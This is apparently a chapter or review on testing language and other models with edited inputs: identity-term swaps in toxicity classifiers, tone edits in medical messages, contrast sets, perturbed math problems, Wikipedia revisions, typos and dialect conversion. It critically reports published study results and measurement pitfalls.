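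To measure the fault, Garg and colleagues replaced identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Asian" with one another and recorded how far the score f moved on average:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\text{average over } x' \text{ of } |f(x)-f(x')|$$

The average gap between the scores of the two versions was 0.14 on short non-toxic comments. The researchers then trained new models with a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. The strongest penalty reduced the gap to 0.002 for terms used in training, but only to 0.076 for terms not used in training, where the original model's gap was 0.091.

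Replacing one identity group with another should sometimes change a comment's toxicity score. Changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight", for example, removes a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among non-toxic comments, since a comment that is toxic only because it attacks one group usually stops being toxic when another group is named instead. They therefore based their main results on non-toxic comments. Even in these comments, the score should sometimes change, as when a program changes "black power" to "white power".

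Ignoring this led to new errors. The model with the strongest penalty misclassified 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original model had classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the group term mattered to the label. The penalized model also correctly classified 20 such comments that the original had got wrong, none of them asymmetric. The standard measure of overall performance barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

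Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments still reduced the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned to treat the terms as nearly the same word everywhere. Another method replaced every listed term with one marker, so the model gave the same score whichever term appeared. It gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a toxicity score of 61%, although neither is toxic.

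### Patients' messages

In medicine, it is harder to say which wording should matter. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that they considered medically irrelevant. They used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old.

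Each model answered every version three times. A language model then identified whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. Advice also varies when a model is asked about the same message again, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which it changed for the original message. The table shows the remaining rate of change for advice on managing at home. The last column is a judgement about the edits, not a finding of the study.

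| Alteration | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | What it might tell a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | How distressed the patient is |
| Hedging ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | How sure the patient is |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | Little, in these cases |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | Little, in these cases |
| Random typing errors | 7.0 | Almost nothing |
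| Exclamation marks for periods | 6.8 | Perhaps distress |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | Nothing |
| All lower case | 6.0 | Nothing |
| All capitals | 5.4 | Perhaps distress |

Advice on seeing a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. The margins of error in the table are roughly 2 to 5 points, so the order of the lower rows means little.

Gourabathina and colleagues think none of this advice should have changed, because the illness is the same in every version. They link hedged and emotional language to women and to patients with health anxiety, so a model that reacts to tone could give some groups worse care. The advice often shifted toward less care. After the edits with colorful language, the share of cases in which models wrongly stopped advising against self-care, judged by clinicians' labels, rose by 5.9 percentage points.

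One can also argue that some of the edits changed the evidence. One original message said "I've developed a rash", and its hedged version begins "I think I've developed a rash". A strict check for entailment in both directions would reject this pair. The study's own reasoning supports the argument. If hedging is a sign of health anxiety, it gives a doctor information about the patient, and the doctor might reasonably ask more questions. The figure of 5.9 points also relies on labels carried over from the original messages, which the clinicians had judged. This argument could justify a different reply to an anxious patient, but not sending home someone who needs care.

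Extra spaces, lower case and random typing errors that leave the words readable give no information about an illness, so people would hardly dispute that the advice should stay the same. With extra spaces and lower case, it still changed by about 6 points more than on a repeated question. It is nearly as clear that the gender edits should not change the advice in these cases. Migraine, for example, is more common in women, but a man and a woman should both see a doctor after a first seizure. People could disagree about colorful language, hedging and, to a lesser extent, exclamation marks and capitals. Since even lower case changed so much advice, part of the larger effect of tone is probably a reaction to any edit.

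Another experiment, in which the models had to name a diagnosis for 1,333 written cases, supports this reading. The researchers left out the two edits that changed tone. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after each of the other seven edits, including 6.7 to 9.1 points after extra spaces were added. The correct diagnosis can't depend on spacing, so these losses are failures of the models.

For the disputed edits, a tester could ask clinicians to judge the altered messages afresh. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 36 medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. Three students judged each version of a case, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The students agreed with each other only modestly, so a single gold answer would have been doubtful even for the original messages. On the gender and style edits, they usually agreed with each other less than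 the four models did.

The study concludes that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. It used mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the altered ones. But mutual information is also low when someone gives nearly the same answer to every case, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that says "yes" to 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores at most 0.10, while a person who says "yes" to half of them and changes 20% of the answers scores 0.19 and so looks more stable.

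When GPT-4 rewrote the cases as conversations or summaries, the study instead counted changed answers, and the students changed theirs more often than the models did. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the new versions may have lost medical information, which would have given the students reason to change their answers. Counting changes also favors a model that always gives the same answer. The study's finding that models react more to style and people more to format may therefore be partly due to its use of different measures.

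## Edits that should change the answer

If every edit in a test is harmless, the correct answer never changes, so the test can't expose a model that gives the same answer after every edit. The table shows six invented reviews, each paired with an edited version. The first three edits keep the review's verdict and the last three reverse it. Model G always gives the edited review the same answer as the original. Model H changes its answer after some of the edits and makes one mistake.

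| Original | Edited version | Correct answers | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was good. | The film was good. | + + | + + | + + |
| I'd gladly watch it again. | I'd happily watch it again. | + + | + + | + − |
| The jokes fall flat. | The jokes fell flat. | − − | − − | − − |
| The movie was good. | The movie was no good. | + − | + + | + − |
| I'd gladly watch it again. | I'd never watch it again. | + − | + + | + − |
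| The jokes fall flat. | The jokes never fall flat. | − + | − − | − + |

A tester who used only the first three pairs would score Model G three out of three for consistency and Model H two out of three. Over all six pairs, Model G gets both versions right three times and Model H five times.

Accuracy alone can hide this fault. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of misogyny detection in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), notes that a model that gets only one version in a pair right still earns 50% accuracy. The study therefore also counts the pairs that a model gets entirely right. If a model's accuracy over a set of pairs is a, the share of pairs it gets entirely right can be anywhere from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. A model with 75% accuracy may get both versions right in as few as half of the pairs.

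CheckList's directional tests also include edits that should change the answer, but they often specify only the direction of the change. For the tests below, someone has to supply a new gold label for each edited text.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers write the edits and the new labels by hand for ten datasets. In most cases these were the people who had built the dataset. A contrast set C(x) is a group of slightly edited versions of one test example x, most of them with a new correct answer. A model passes the set only if it answers the original correctly and

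$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

Gardner and colleagues define a model's contrast consistency as the share of sets it passes. Unlike consistency as defined earlier, this measure requires the answers to be correct and usually to differ.

The researchers wanted to expose shortcuts that work on ordinary test questions. In DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the passage. They changed "shortest" to "longest", swapped the dates of two events, or added a step of reasoning. They spent one to three minutes on most edits. They didn't consult a model while writing them, so the edits don't target one model's weaknesses as an attack does.

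| Task | Score on originals | Score on edited versions | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions about numbers and events (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Who or what a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Sentence structure (English parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The models tested were strong for 2020. To find out whether the edited examples were harder, the researchers answered samples of their colleagues' edited examples from four datasets. Their accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9% on film reviews. On Quoref it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so part of the model's loss there probably reflects harder questions.

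The parser's result is the clearest case of a model that ignores an edit. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs with "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" describes how they demanded. The parser got exactly one version right in about 76% of the pairs, a figure calculated from the three published percentages. This is the expected result if the parser chooses "talks" or "demanded" without using the words after "with". Gardner and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

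### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, reversed the usual order by choosing the new label before anyone edited the text. They asked crowdworkers to revise each text to fit its new label without needless changes. In one film review, a worker changed the description of a sports movie scene from "one of the worst" to "one of the wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%. For sentence pairs in the inference task, three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

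The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews fell from 80% on originals to 51% on the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. But on natural language inference, the accuracy of BERT trained on all 500,000 original sentence pairs fell from 90.4% to 54.3% on pairs whose first sentence workers had rewritten.

Another experiment suggests why. A small model that saw only the second sentence of each pair still labeled 69% of the original pairs correctly, because crowdworkers' habits had left clues in that sentence. When the first sentence changed and the second did not, its accuracy fell to 15.4%, because it kept its old answers on pairs whose correct answers had changed. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

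Kaushik and colleagues also used the rewritten texts for training. Trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them rewritten, BERT scored 88.5% on original reviews and 95.1% on rewritten ones. Trained on 3,400 originals, it scored 90.2% on originals and 86.1% on rewritten reviews. Some of the gain on rewritten reviews may come from learning how the crowdworkers write, because another BERT model distinguished rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time. But the mixed training also helped on reviews from elsewhere, raising accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%.

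Training on edited texts carries some risk even when the new labels are correct. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes what happens when editors change only a few of the features that matter. Suppose they always replace "great" with "awful" and leave a sarcastic closing line alone. The closing line then appears equally often under both labels, and a model trained on the pairs may learn to ignore sarcasm.

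### How newer models score

The models in both studies are now outdated. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested two much stronger models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On the DROP contrast sets, o3-mini scored 84.3 on the original questions but got every version right in only 53.5% of the sets. Llama scored 70.9 on the original questions and got every version right in 35.5% of the sets.

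They also used CondaQA, a benchmark of questions about what follows from a negated statement. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. The question is whether he could use the guitar after the fire, and one edit adds the guitar to the losses. Each passage has three edited versions: a paraphrase, a change in what the negation covers, and a version without the negation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people and models got every listed version right.

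| Versions that had to be right | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 91.9 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| Original and paraphrase | 93.6 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| Original and changed coverage | 86.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Original and negation removed | 88.2 | 56.9 | 67.3 |
| All four | 81.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |

People score higher on two versions than on one, so the rows can't cover exactly the same questions. But paraphrasing lowered each model's score by only two or three points, while the edits that can change the answer lowered it by 11 to 17. A tester who used only paraphrases would have concluded that both models were stable.

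Both models are about two years old, so these scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In the newer paper *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, by contrast, a frontier model labeled all 416 items of a contrast set correctly without seeing the gold labels, but this result is hard to interpret because the same model had written the items.

Gill and colleagues found that edits written by a model tend to be easier for language models than edits written by people, even when their labels are valid. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and CondaQA, and kept only those that a researcher judged valid and for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the answer. On DROP, GPT-4o got both the question and its edited version right in 60% of the model-written pairs, compared with 34% of the human-written ones. For o3-mini, the figures were 76% and 60%. Llama was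 an exception on parts of CondaQA. Researchers who compared the edits often preferred the model's, which followed the instructions more closely.

### Excessive invariance

A model shows excessive invariance if it gives the same answer after the input changes in a way that should change the answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that could also run backward, from its internal numbers to a picture. Only some of these numbers determined the class. They combined those numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier backward. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

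Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence a person would.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that training a model to resist small changes can make it more likely to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. Such training sets a limit ε and teaches the model to give the same answer to every input within that distance of the original. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an input a new correct label. If ε is larger than ε*, the training requires a wrong answer. Keeping ε at or below ε* avoids this, but the training then leaves out harmless changes larger than ε.

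The trade-off appears when distance is measured by the number of changed words. "The movie was bad" is one word away from "The movie was good", while the faithful rewording "I enjoyed every minute" shares no words with "The movie was good". If the model must keep its label whenever one word changes, it has to call "The movie was bad" positive, and the rule still doesn't cover the rewording. No limit can cover the rewording without also covering the change to "bad", because that change is the smaller edit.

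Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure, which would solve this problem, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If texts with the same label were always closer to each other than to texts with a different label, any new text could be classified by copying the label of its nearest neighbor. The same argument applies to the similarity filters described earlier, because a filter that rejected every edit that changes the label, and no others, would already need the correct labels.

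Their experiments used pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One model had a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and for 88% of them most people then saw a different digit. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the 50. The proof was valid, but it defined the correct answer as the digit's original label. A program also altered 100 digits within the same limit, and people saw a different digit in more than a third of them. On those, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

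Ordinary test data doesn't reveal the problem because it contains few pairs of similar inputs with different labels. Neat, centered images of different digits are distinct enough that a model can ignore large changes and still label every image correctly. Film reviews, likewise, rarely come in pairs that differ only by "not".

The evidence for text is less complete. The parser and the model that read only one sentence were both too invariant, but nobody had trained them to resist edits, so they don't show a trade-off. Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifiers come closer to showing one, because the penalty that evened out their scores also made them miss some toxic comments in which the identity term mattered.

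### Training on wrong carried-over labels

To make a model more robust, developers often add altered texts to the training data and keep the original labels. If an edit changed the correct answer, this trains the model to ignore the words that changed it.

Suppose a training set contains 100 negative reviews with the phrase "hardly funny". A program then changes "very funny" to "hardly funny" in 150 positive reviews and keeps their labels. Of the 250 reviews with the phrase, 60% are now labeled positive, so a model that relies on the phrase will do best on the training data by treating it as praise. If the developer also uses this program to make the test set, the model will seem to have improved, because the edited test reviews keep their old labels too.

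The amount of bad data can be substantial. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 22% of the altered reviews in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study had changed their label. Human editors, such as Wikipedia's, also change facts, so retraining on passages they have revised requires the same check as retraining on text altered by programs.

Training is safer when the changes are certain to be harmless. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during training, and the models then agreed with people more often on the altered digits. The models still did worse than an ordinary network when they were also trained to resist large pixel changes. The closest equivalents in text are extra spaces and similar formatting changes. For riskier edits, a developer can follow Kaushik and colleagues and include both the original and the edited text, each with its own correct label.

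### Familiar problems with new answers

Several recent tests alter a well-known problem so that a remembered answer or method no longer works. Because these changes matter, a lower score on such a test is not evidence that a model is sensitive to harmless ones. The model may have reacted too little and repeated what worked before, or the new problem may be harder. A developer who mistook the result for oversensitivity and trained the model to ignore more edits could make it worse.

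For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each problem, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. Both edits change the answer, but the original method still works after the simple edit and fails after the hard one. The students worked out the new answers, a second student checked each one, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which o1-mini gave a different answer.

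OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple edits and 78.5% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. The simple edits also change the answers, so o1-mini's score on them shows that it had not merely memorized answers. The hard edits require more difficult mathematics by design, so the lower scores on them reflect both the added difficulty and the alteration itself.

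In one problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version fixes the order of the presenters and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is now 1/36, because the second presenter must have the middle seat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard edits, all from problems it could solve in an easier version, and attributed 40% of the errors to habits like this. With only 20 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds.

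Automatic similarity scores would hardly have distinguished hard edits from simple ones. When the researchers used an embedding to match each edited problem to its original among all 279 originals, the correct one nearly always ranked first for both kinds of edit.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) had a program calculate the new labels. In one school problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A language model writes this as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and the program checks that it gives the known answer. The model then proposes new numbers, 30 and a fifth, and the program computes 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the model lists the phrases to replace, and the program replaces them. Further automatic checks look for numbers that the edit missed.

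The researchers started from problems that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved. GPT-OSS scored 87.8% on the altered problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6% and Google's Gemma 4 scored 74.2%. All three scored above 96% on two collections of simpler problems.

Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%. But only GPT-OSS had solved every source problem. Gemma 4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 GSM8K originals, so it can't have solved more than 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. Its real drop is probably well below 26 points. Even for GPT-OSS, some of the 12 points may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers selected problems it had answered correctly once and did not retest it on the originals.

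Faulty problems may account for some of the rest. Of the simpler problems, 94% and 96% passed the checks, but only 39% of those from GSM8K did. GSM8K problems often mention one quantity in several phrases, and if an edit updates one phrase but misses another, the text no longer matches the computed answer. The largest drops were on GSM8K, where the program most often failed to produce sound problems, and no one checked every accepted problem by hand.

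Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of these", which then becomes the correct answer. As a comparison, they replace a wrong option with the same phrase, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. They tested twelve small, older models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of the scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, and on MUSR, which tests reasoning about stories.

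| Model and benchmark | Original | Phrase replaces a wrong option | Phrase replaces the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4, MMLU | 76.9 | 78.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | 68.0 | 71.1 | 14.8 |
| phi-4, MUSR | 50.1 | 56.0 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, MUSR | 34.4 | 13.8 | 66.7 |

On MMLU, replacing a wrong option with "None of these" did not lower scores, so the new wording alone can't explain the collapse when the phrase replaced the correct option. The models seem to avoid choosing "None of these". Llama 3.1 scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

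Some of the new labels are also doubtful. If a question asks what is "most likely" and the edit removes the best option, one of the remaining options may become the most likely. Choosing it would then be reasonable, but the test counts it as wrong.

On MUSR, eight of the twelve models scored higher after the correct option was removed. Kodavali and Singh observe that models favor "None of these" when a question has only two or three options. Llama 3.2's two altered scores fit this explanation, because a model that tends to choose that phrase regardless of the story will score higher when the phrase is correct and lower when it is not.

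## Changes that people make themselves: revisions, typing errors and dialect

Tests built on changes that people make themselves, such as Wikipedia revisions, typing errors and dialect, should be a better guide to ordinary use than tests built on a program's edits. But the tester still reuses the original text's answer, and a natural change can make that answer wrong too.

### Revised Wikipedia passages

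Wu and colleagues tested 42 models on nine reading-comprehension benchmarks with passages from English Wikipedia. In SQuAD, the best known of these, a model answers a question by copying a phrase from a paragraph. SQuAD 2.0, a later version, adds questions that the paragraph does not answer.

The researchers retrieved the history of each article and compared every revision with the one before it. When an editor changed a paragraph and both versions were longer than 500 characters, they kept the two as a pair. If the older version matched a benchmark passage, they replaced the passage with the newer version and left the questions and answers unchanged. They kept a revised passage only if it still contained all the accepted answers to at least one question.

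The table gives the change in score relative to the original score. Encoder models, such as BERT, pick an answer out of the passage, while the other models write one.

| Questions | Models | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, all revised passages | 16 encoder models | −0.2% to −1.5% |
| SQuAD, all revised passages | Models that write answers | +0.4% to −5.4% |
| SQuAD, questions selected for encoder models' failures | Models that write answers | −4.4% to −28.3% |
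| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 13 language models | −3.9% on average |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 13 language models | −22.2% on average |

On the complete SQuAD sets, revisions had little effect on performance. Even on answerable questions alone, no encoder model's performance fell by more than 3.1%. Among the models that write answers, only Falcon-7B's fell by more than 1.4%.

The much larger drops in the third row come from two "challenge sets" of 234 and 442 questions. Wu and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one encoder model went from right to wrong. They also used the number of such failures to choose which version in each pair of passages counted as the original. The sets can therefore show that newer models share some weaknesses with older ones, but they greatly exaggerate how often a revision would mislead a newer model in ordinary use.

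### Does the revised passage still support the answer?

If the answer string still appears in a passage after a revision, that is weak evidence that the answer is still correct. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, and an editor corrects this to "opened in 1931 and carried its first trains in 1932". The string "1932" is still there, but the correct answer to "When did the bridge open?" is now 1931.

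Wu and colleagues had people check 210 revised passages from SQuAD 2.0 on which at least one encoder model had answered correctly before the revision and incorrectly after it. Two annotators answered the question from the revised passage alone, and a third settled disagreements. In 86% of cases, the majority gave the original answer. The other 14% includes passages that no longer supported that answer, but may also include mistakes by the annotators, who did not answer the same questions from the original passages.

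This check did not cover the challenge sets. If 14% of their questions were also invalid, the smaller set would contain about 33 invalid questions out of 234. GPT-4o answered 218 of the 234 correctly with the original passages and 201 with the revised ones, a net loss of 17. Invalid questions alone could produce that loss if only about half of them were marked correct before the revision and wrong after it. No language model lost more than 13.7 percentage points on either set, so a 14% rate of invalid questions could in principle account for every drop.

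That is an upper limit, because a model would have to fail on nearly every invalid question to reach it. But the invalid share may be higher than 14%, because the challenge sets favor edits on which many encoder models failed, and an edit that removes the answer should make most models fail.

Some of the failures are clearly model errors. One question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the University of Chicago, and both versions of the passage name Jon Corzine. The newer version adds nine other graduates, including two former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B named one of those two instead. In another example, an edit made the original "no answer" label doubtful. A question about what Jacksonville suffered from after World War I had no answer, because the passage described urban sprawl after World War II. A vandal then changed the war's number in that sentence,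 and two models answered "rapid urban sprawl".

Where an edit fell mattered more to whether models failed than what type of edit it was. Annotators sorted the edits by purpose, such as rephrasing, adding facts or vandalism, and found a similar mix whether the models failed or not. But among answerable questions, the sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that every encoder model got right, and in only 34.5% of those where at least one model failed. Edits to that sentence are also the most likely to make the old answer wrong.

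The 22% drop on DROP is the hardest to interpret. Individual models lost between 8% and 43%, and the human check did not cover this benchmark. If an editor adds a third touchdown to a description of a game, the answer to "How many touchdowns were there?" changes from 2 to 3, but the old answer would still pass the filter if a "2" appeared elsewhere in the passage. The drop may reflect poor arithmetic on unfamiliar wording, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or a larger share of old answers that the edits made wrong.

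### Misspellings in machine translation

Early evidence on typing errors came from translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) altered transcripts of talks and had models translate them into English. The natural misspellings came from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' writing, and replaced between 40% and 51% of the words. The table shows one model's BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

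| Source language | Clean text | Natural misspellings | Two letters swapped in each longer word | One neighboring key in each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| German | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Czech | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 |

The synthetic errors did more damage, but they also affected more words, so the table does not show that a natural misspelling is milder than a synthetic one. It also does not show the effect of ordinary typing. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues later gave a more realistic figure for that in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), where natural misspellings in 2.4% of German words lowered a model's score only from 34.2 to 32.7.

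Google Translate's score on the German text fell from 38.7 to 18.6 when the text contained natural errors. It rose only to 25.0 when Belinkov and Bisk accepted the first suggestion of Google's spell checker for every mistake. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, the corrections lowered the score slightly.

People cope with jumbled letters much better than these translation models do. According to Belinkov and Bisk, a 2006 study by Rayner and colleagues found that jumbled letters slowed reading by only 11%. Belinkov and Bisk also asked a German speaker to translate a heavily scrambled sentence. The speaker had no trouble with it, while all three of their models produced nonsense. Reading time and translation errors are different measures, however. A reader can slow down or go back over a difficult word, but these models could not, so their difficulty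 appeared as errors.

### Why a misspelling disturbs a model

For most language models, a tokenizer first divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and the model looks up an embedding for each. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. With one extra letter it becomes "youneg", which the tokenizer may split into "you" and "neg". Neither token has much to do with youth, so the model has to infer from the context what they mean together.

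A misspelling therefore changes both the letters and how the tokenizer divides the word. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues used three versions of each text. The clean version had "young" as one token, the misspelled version had "you" and "neg", and the third version kept the correct spelling but forced the tokenizer to split it, for example into "y" and "oung". The task was to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan".

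They then looked for "typo neurons", individual units inside the model that respond especially to misspellings. If s is a unit's average activation on one version of the texts, its score is

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

A unit scores high only if it responds more to misspelled words than to either clean words or correctly spelled words split into pieces. The researchers switched off the 0.5% of units with the highest scores and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen units.

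| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Correct on clean definitions | Correct with one misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 100% | 86% |
| Random units switched off | 98% | 87% |
| Typo neurons switched off | 84% | 73% |

The clean score starts at 100% because the researchers selected definitions the model could solve. Switching off the typo neurons lowered the score by 16 points on clean text and 13 points on misspelled text. The neurons therefore don't only handle typos, and Tsuji and colleagues think they also process grammar and word forms generally. In every model tested, many of these neurons were in the middle layers, where models are thought to combine information from the wider context. Larger models recovered better, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 still solved 95% of the misspelled definitions. The errors were random letters or digits in the most important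 words, so they were harsher than ordinary typing mistakes.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared the effects of keyboard errors and other changes on GPT-2 and two small Qwen models. When 5% of characters were mistyped, GPT-2's continuation differed from its original one by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 when 5% of words were replaced with random words. But the typing errors affected several times as many words, because a 5% chance of error in each character puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words.

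Keyboard errors also made GPT-2's internal activations much less similar to those for the original text than shuffling the words did. Part of this difference comes from how similarity was measured. When a typing error splits "young" into two tokens, every later token shifts by one position, so the comparison pairs activations for different parts of the text.

### Typing errors that imitate a keyboard

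Collections of real typing errors are small, so *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates these errors in 12 languages. It replaces a letter with a neighbor on that language's keyboard, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It puts more errors in longer words and tends to place them in the middle or at the end. It leaves digits and number words unchanged because altering "three" could change the answer to a mathematics problem.

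Speakers judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with 4.8 from a program that made the same four kinds of error without using the keyboard layout. In Arabic, MulTypo did no better than the simpler program. Speakers did not judge whether the text still meant the same or the question still had the same answer. This omission matters most at the highest error rate, seven errors for every ten words.

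Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. With one typing error for every ten words, the smallest tuned Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. Larger models did not always lose less, since the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%. Giving the models more worked examples in the prompt raised their scores but did not reduce the loss from typing errors.

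The effect depended heavily on the language. At the same error rate, the Gemma models' scores rose by 2.0% in English and fell by 1.5% in German, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. The errors affected mathematics most and had fairly little effect on inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. This is plausible, because an inference item often contains several clues to the answer, while misreading one word in a mathematics problem can make the whole calculation wrong.

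### Dialect by rule

A dialect differs from the standard language in grammar, vocabulary and idiom, and these differences are not errors. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) converts standard American English into 50 other varieties, using rules for 189 grammatical features from a database that linguists compiled. One rule turns "There's some food in the fridge" into "It's some food in the fridge". The program always applies a dialect's obligatory features and applies rare ones 30% of the time.

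Ziems and colleagues state that the rules change grammar and preserve meaning, and therefore labels. They checked whether the output was grammatical, but not whether it kept its meaning or labels. Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects compared about 19,000 pairs of sentences and marked changes that seemed ungrammatical. For each of the 92 rules with enough examples, the majority accepted at least 81% of uses. But a question can contain several changes, so errors add up. Speakers fully accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English and only 66.1% in Indian English.

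The speakers corrected or removed the faulty changes. On a test of questions in conversation, BERT scored 77.2 in standard English, 70.8 on the program's Indian English and 72.3 on the corrected questions. RoBERTa scored 81.8, 76.1 and 77.7. The corrections therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent drop for both models. The program's largest effect was in Singapore English, where BERT scored 61.5, but none of the ten groups of speakers came from Singapore.

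Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used the same program on three sets of exam and search questions. They report accuracy losses of up to about 20%, but this figure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so it leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right. Gemma 2B's accuracy on MMLU was 34.1% in both standard and Singapore English, yet its loss by this measure was 21.6%, because it was often guessing among four options and different wording led to different guesses.

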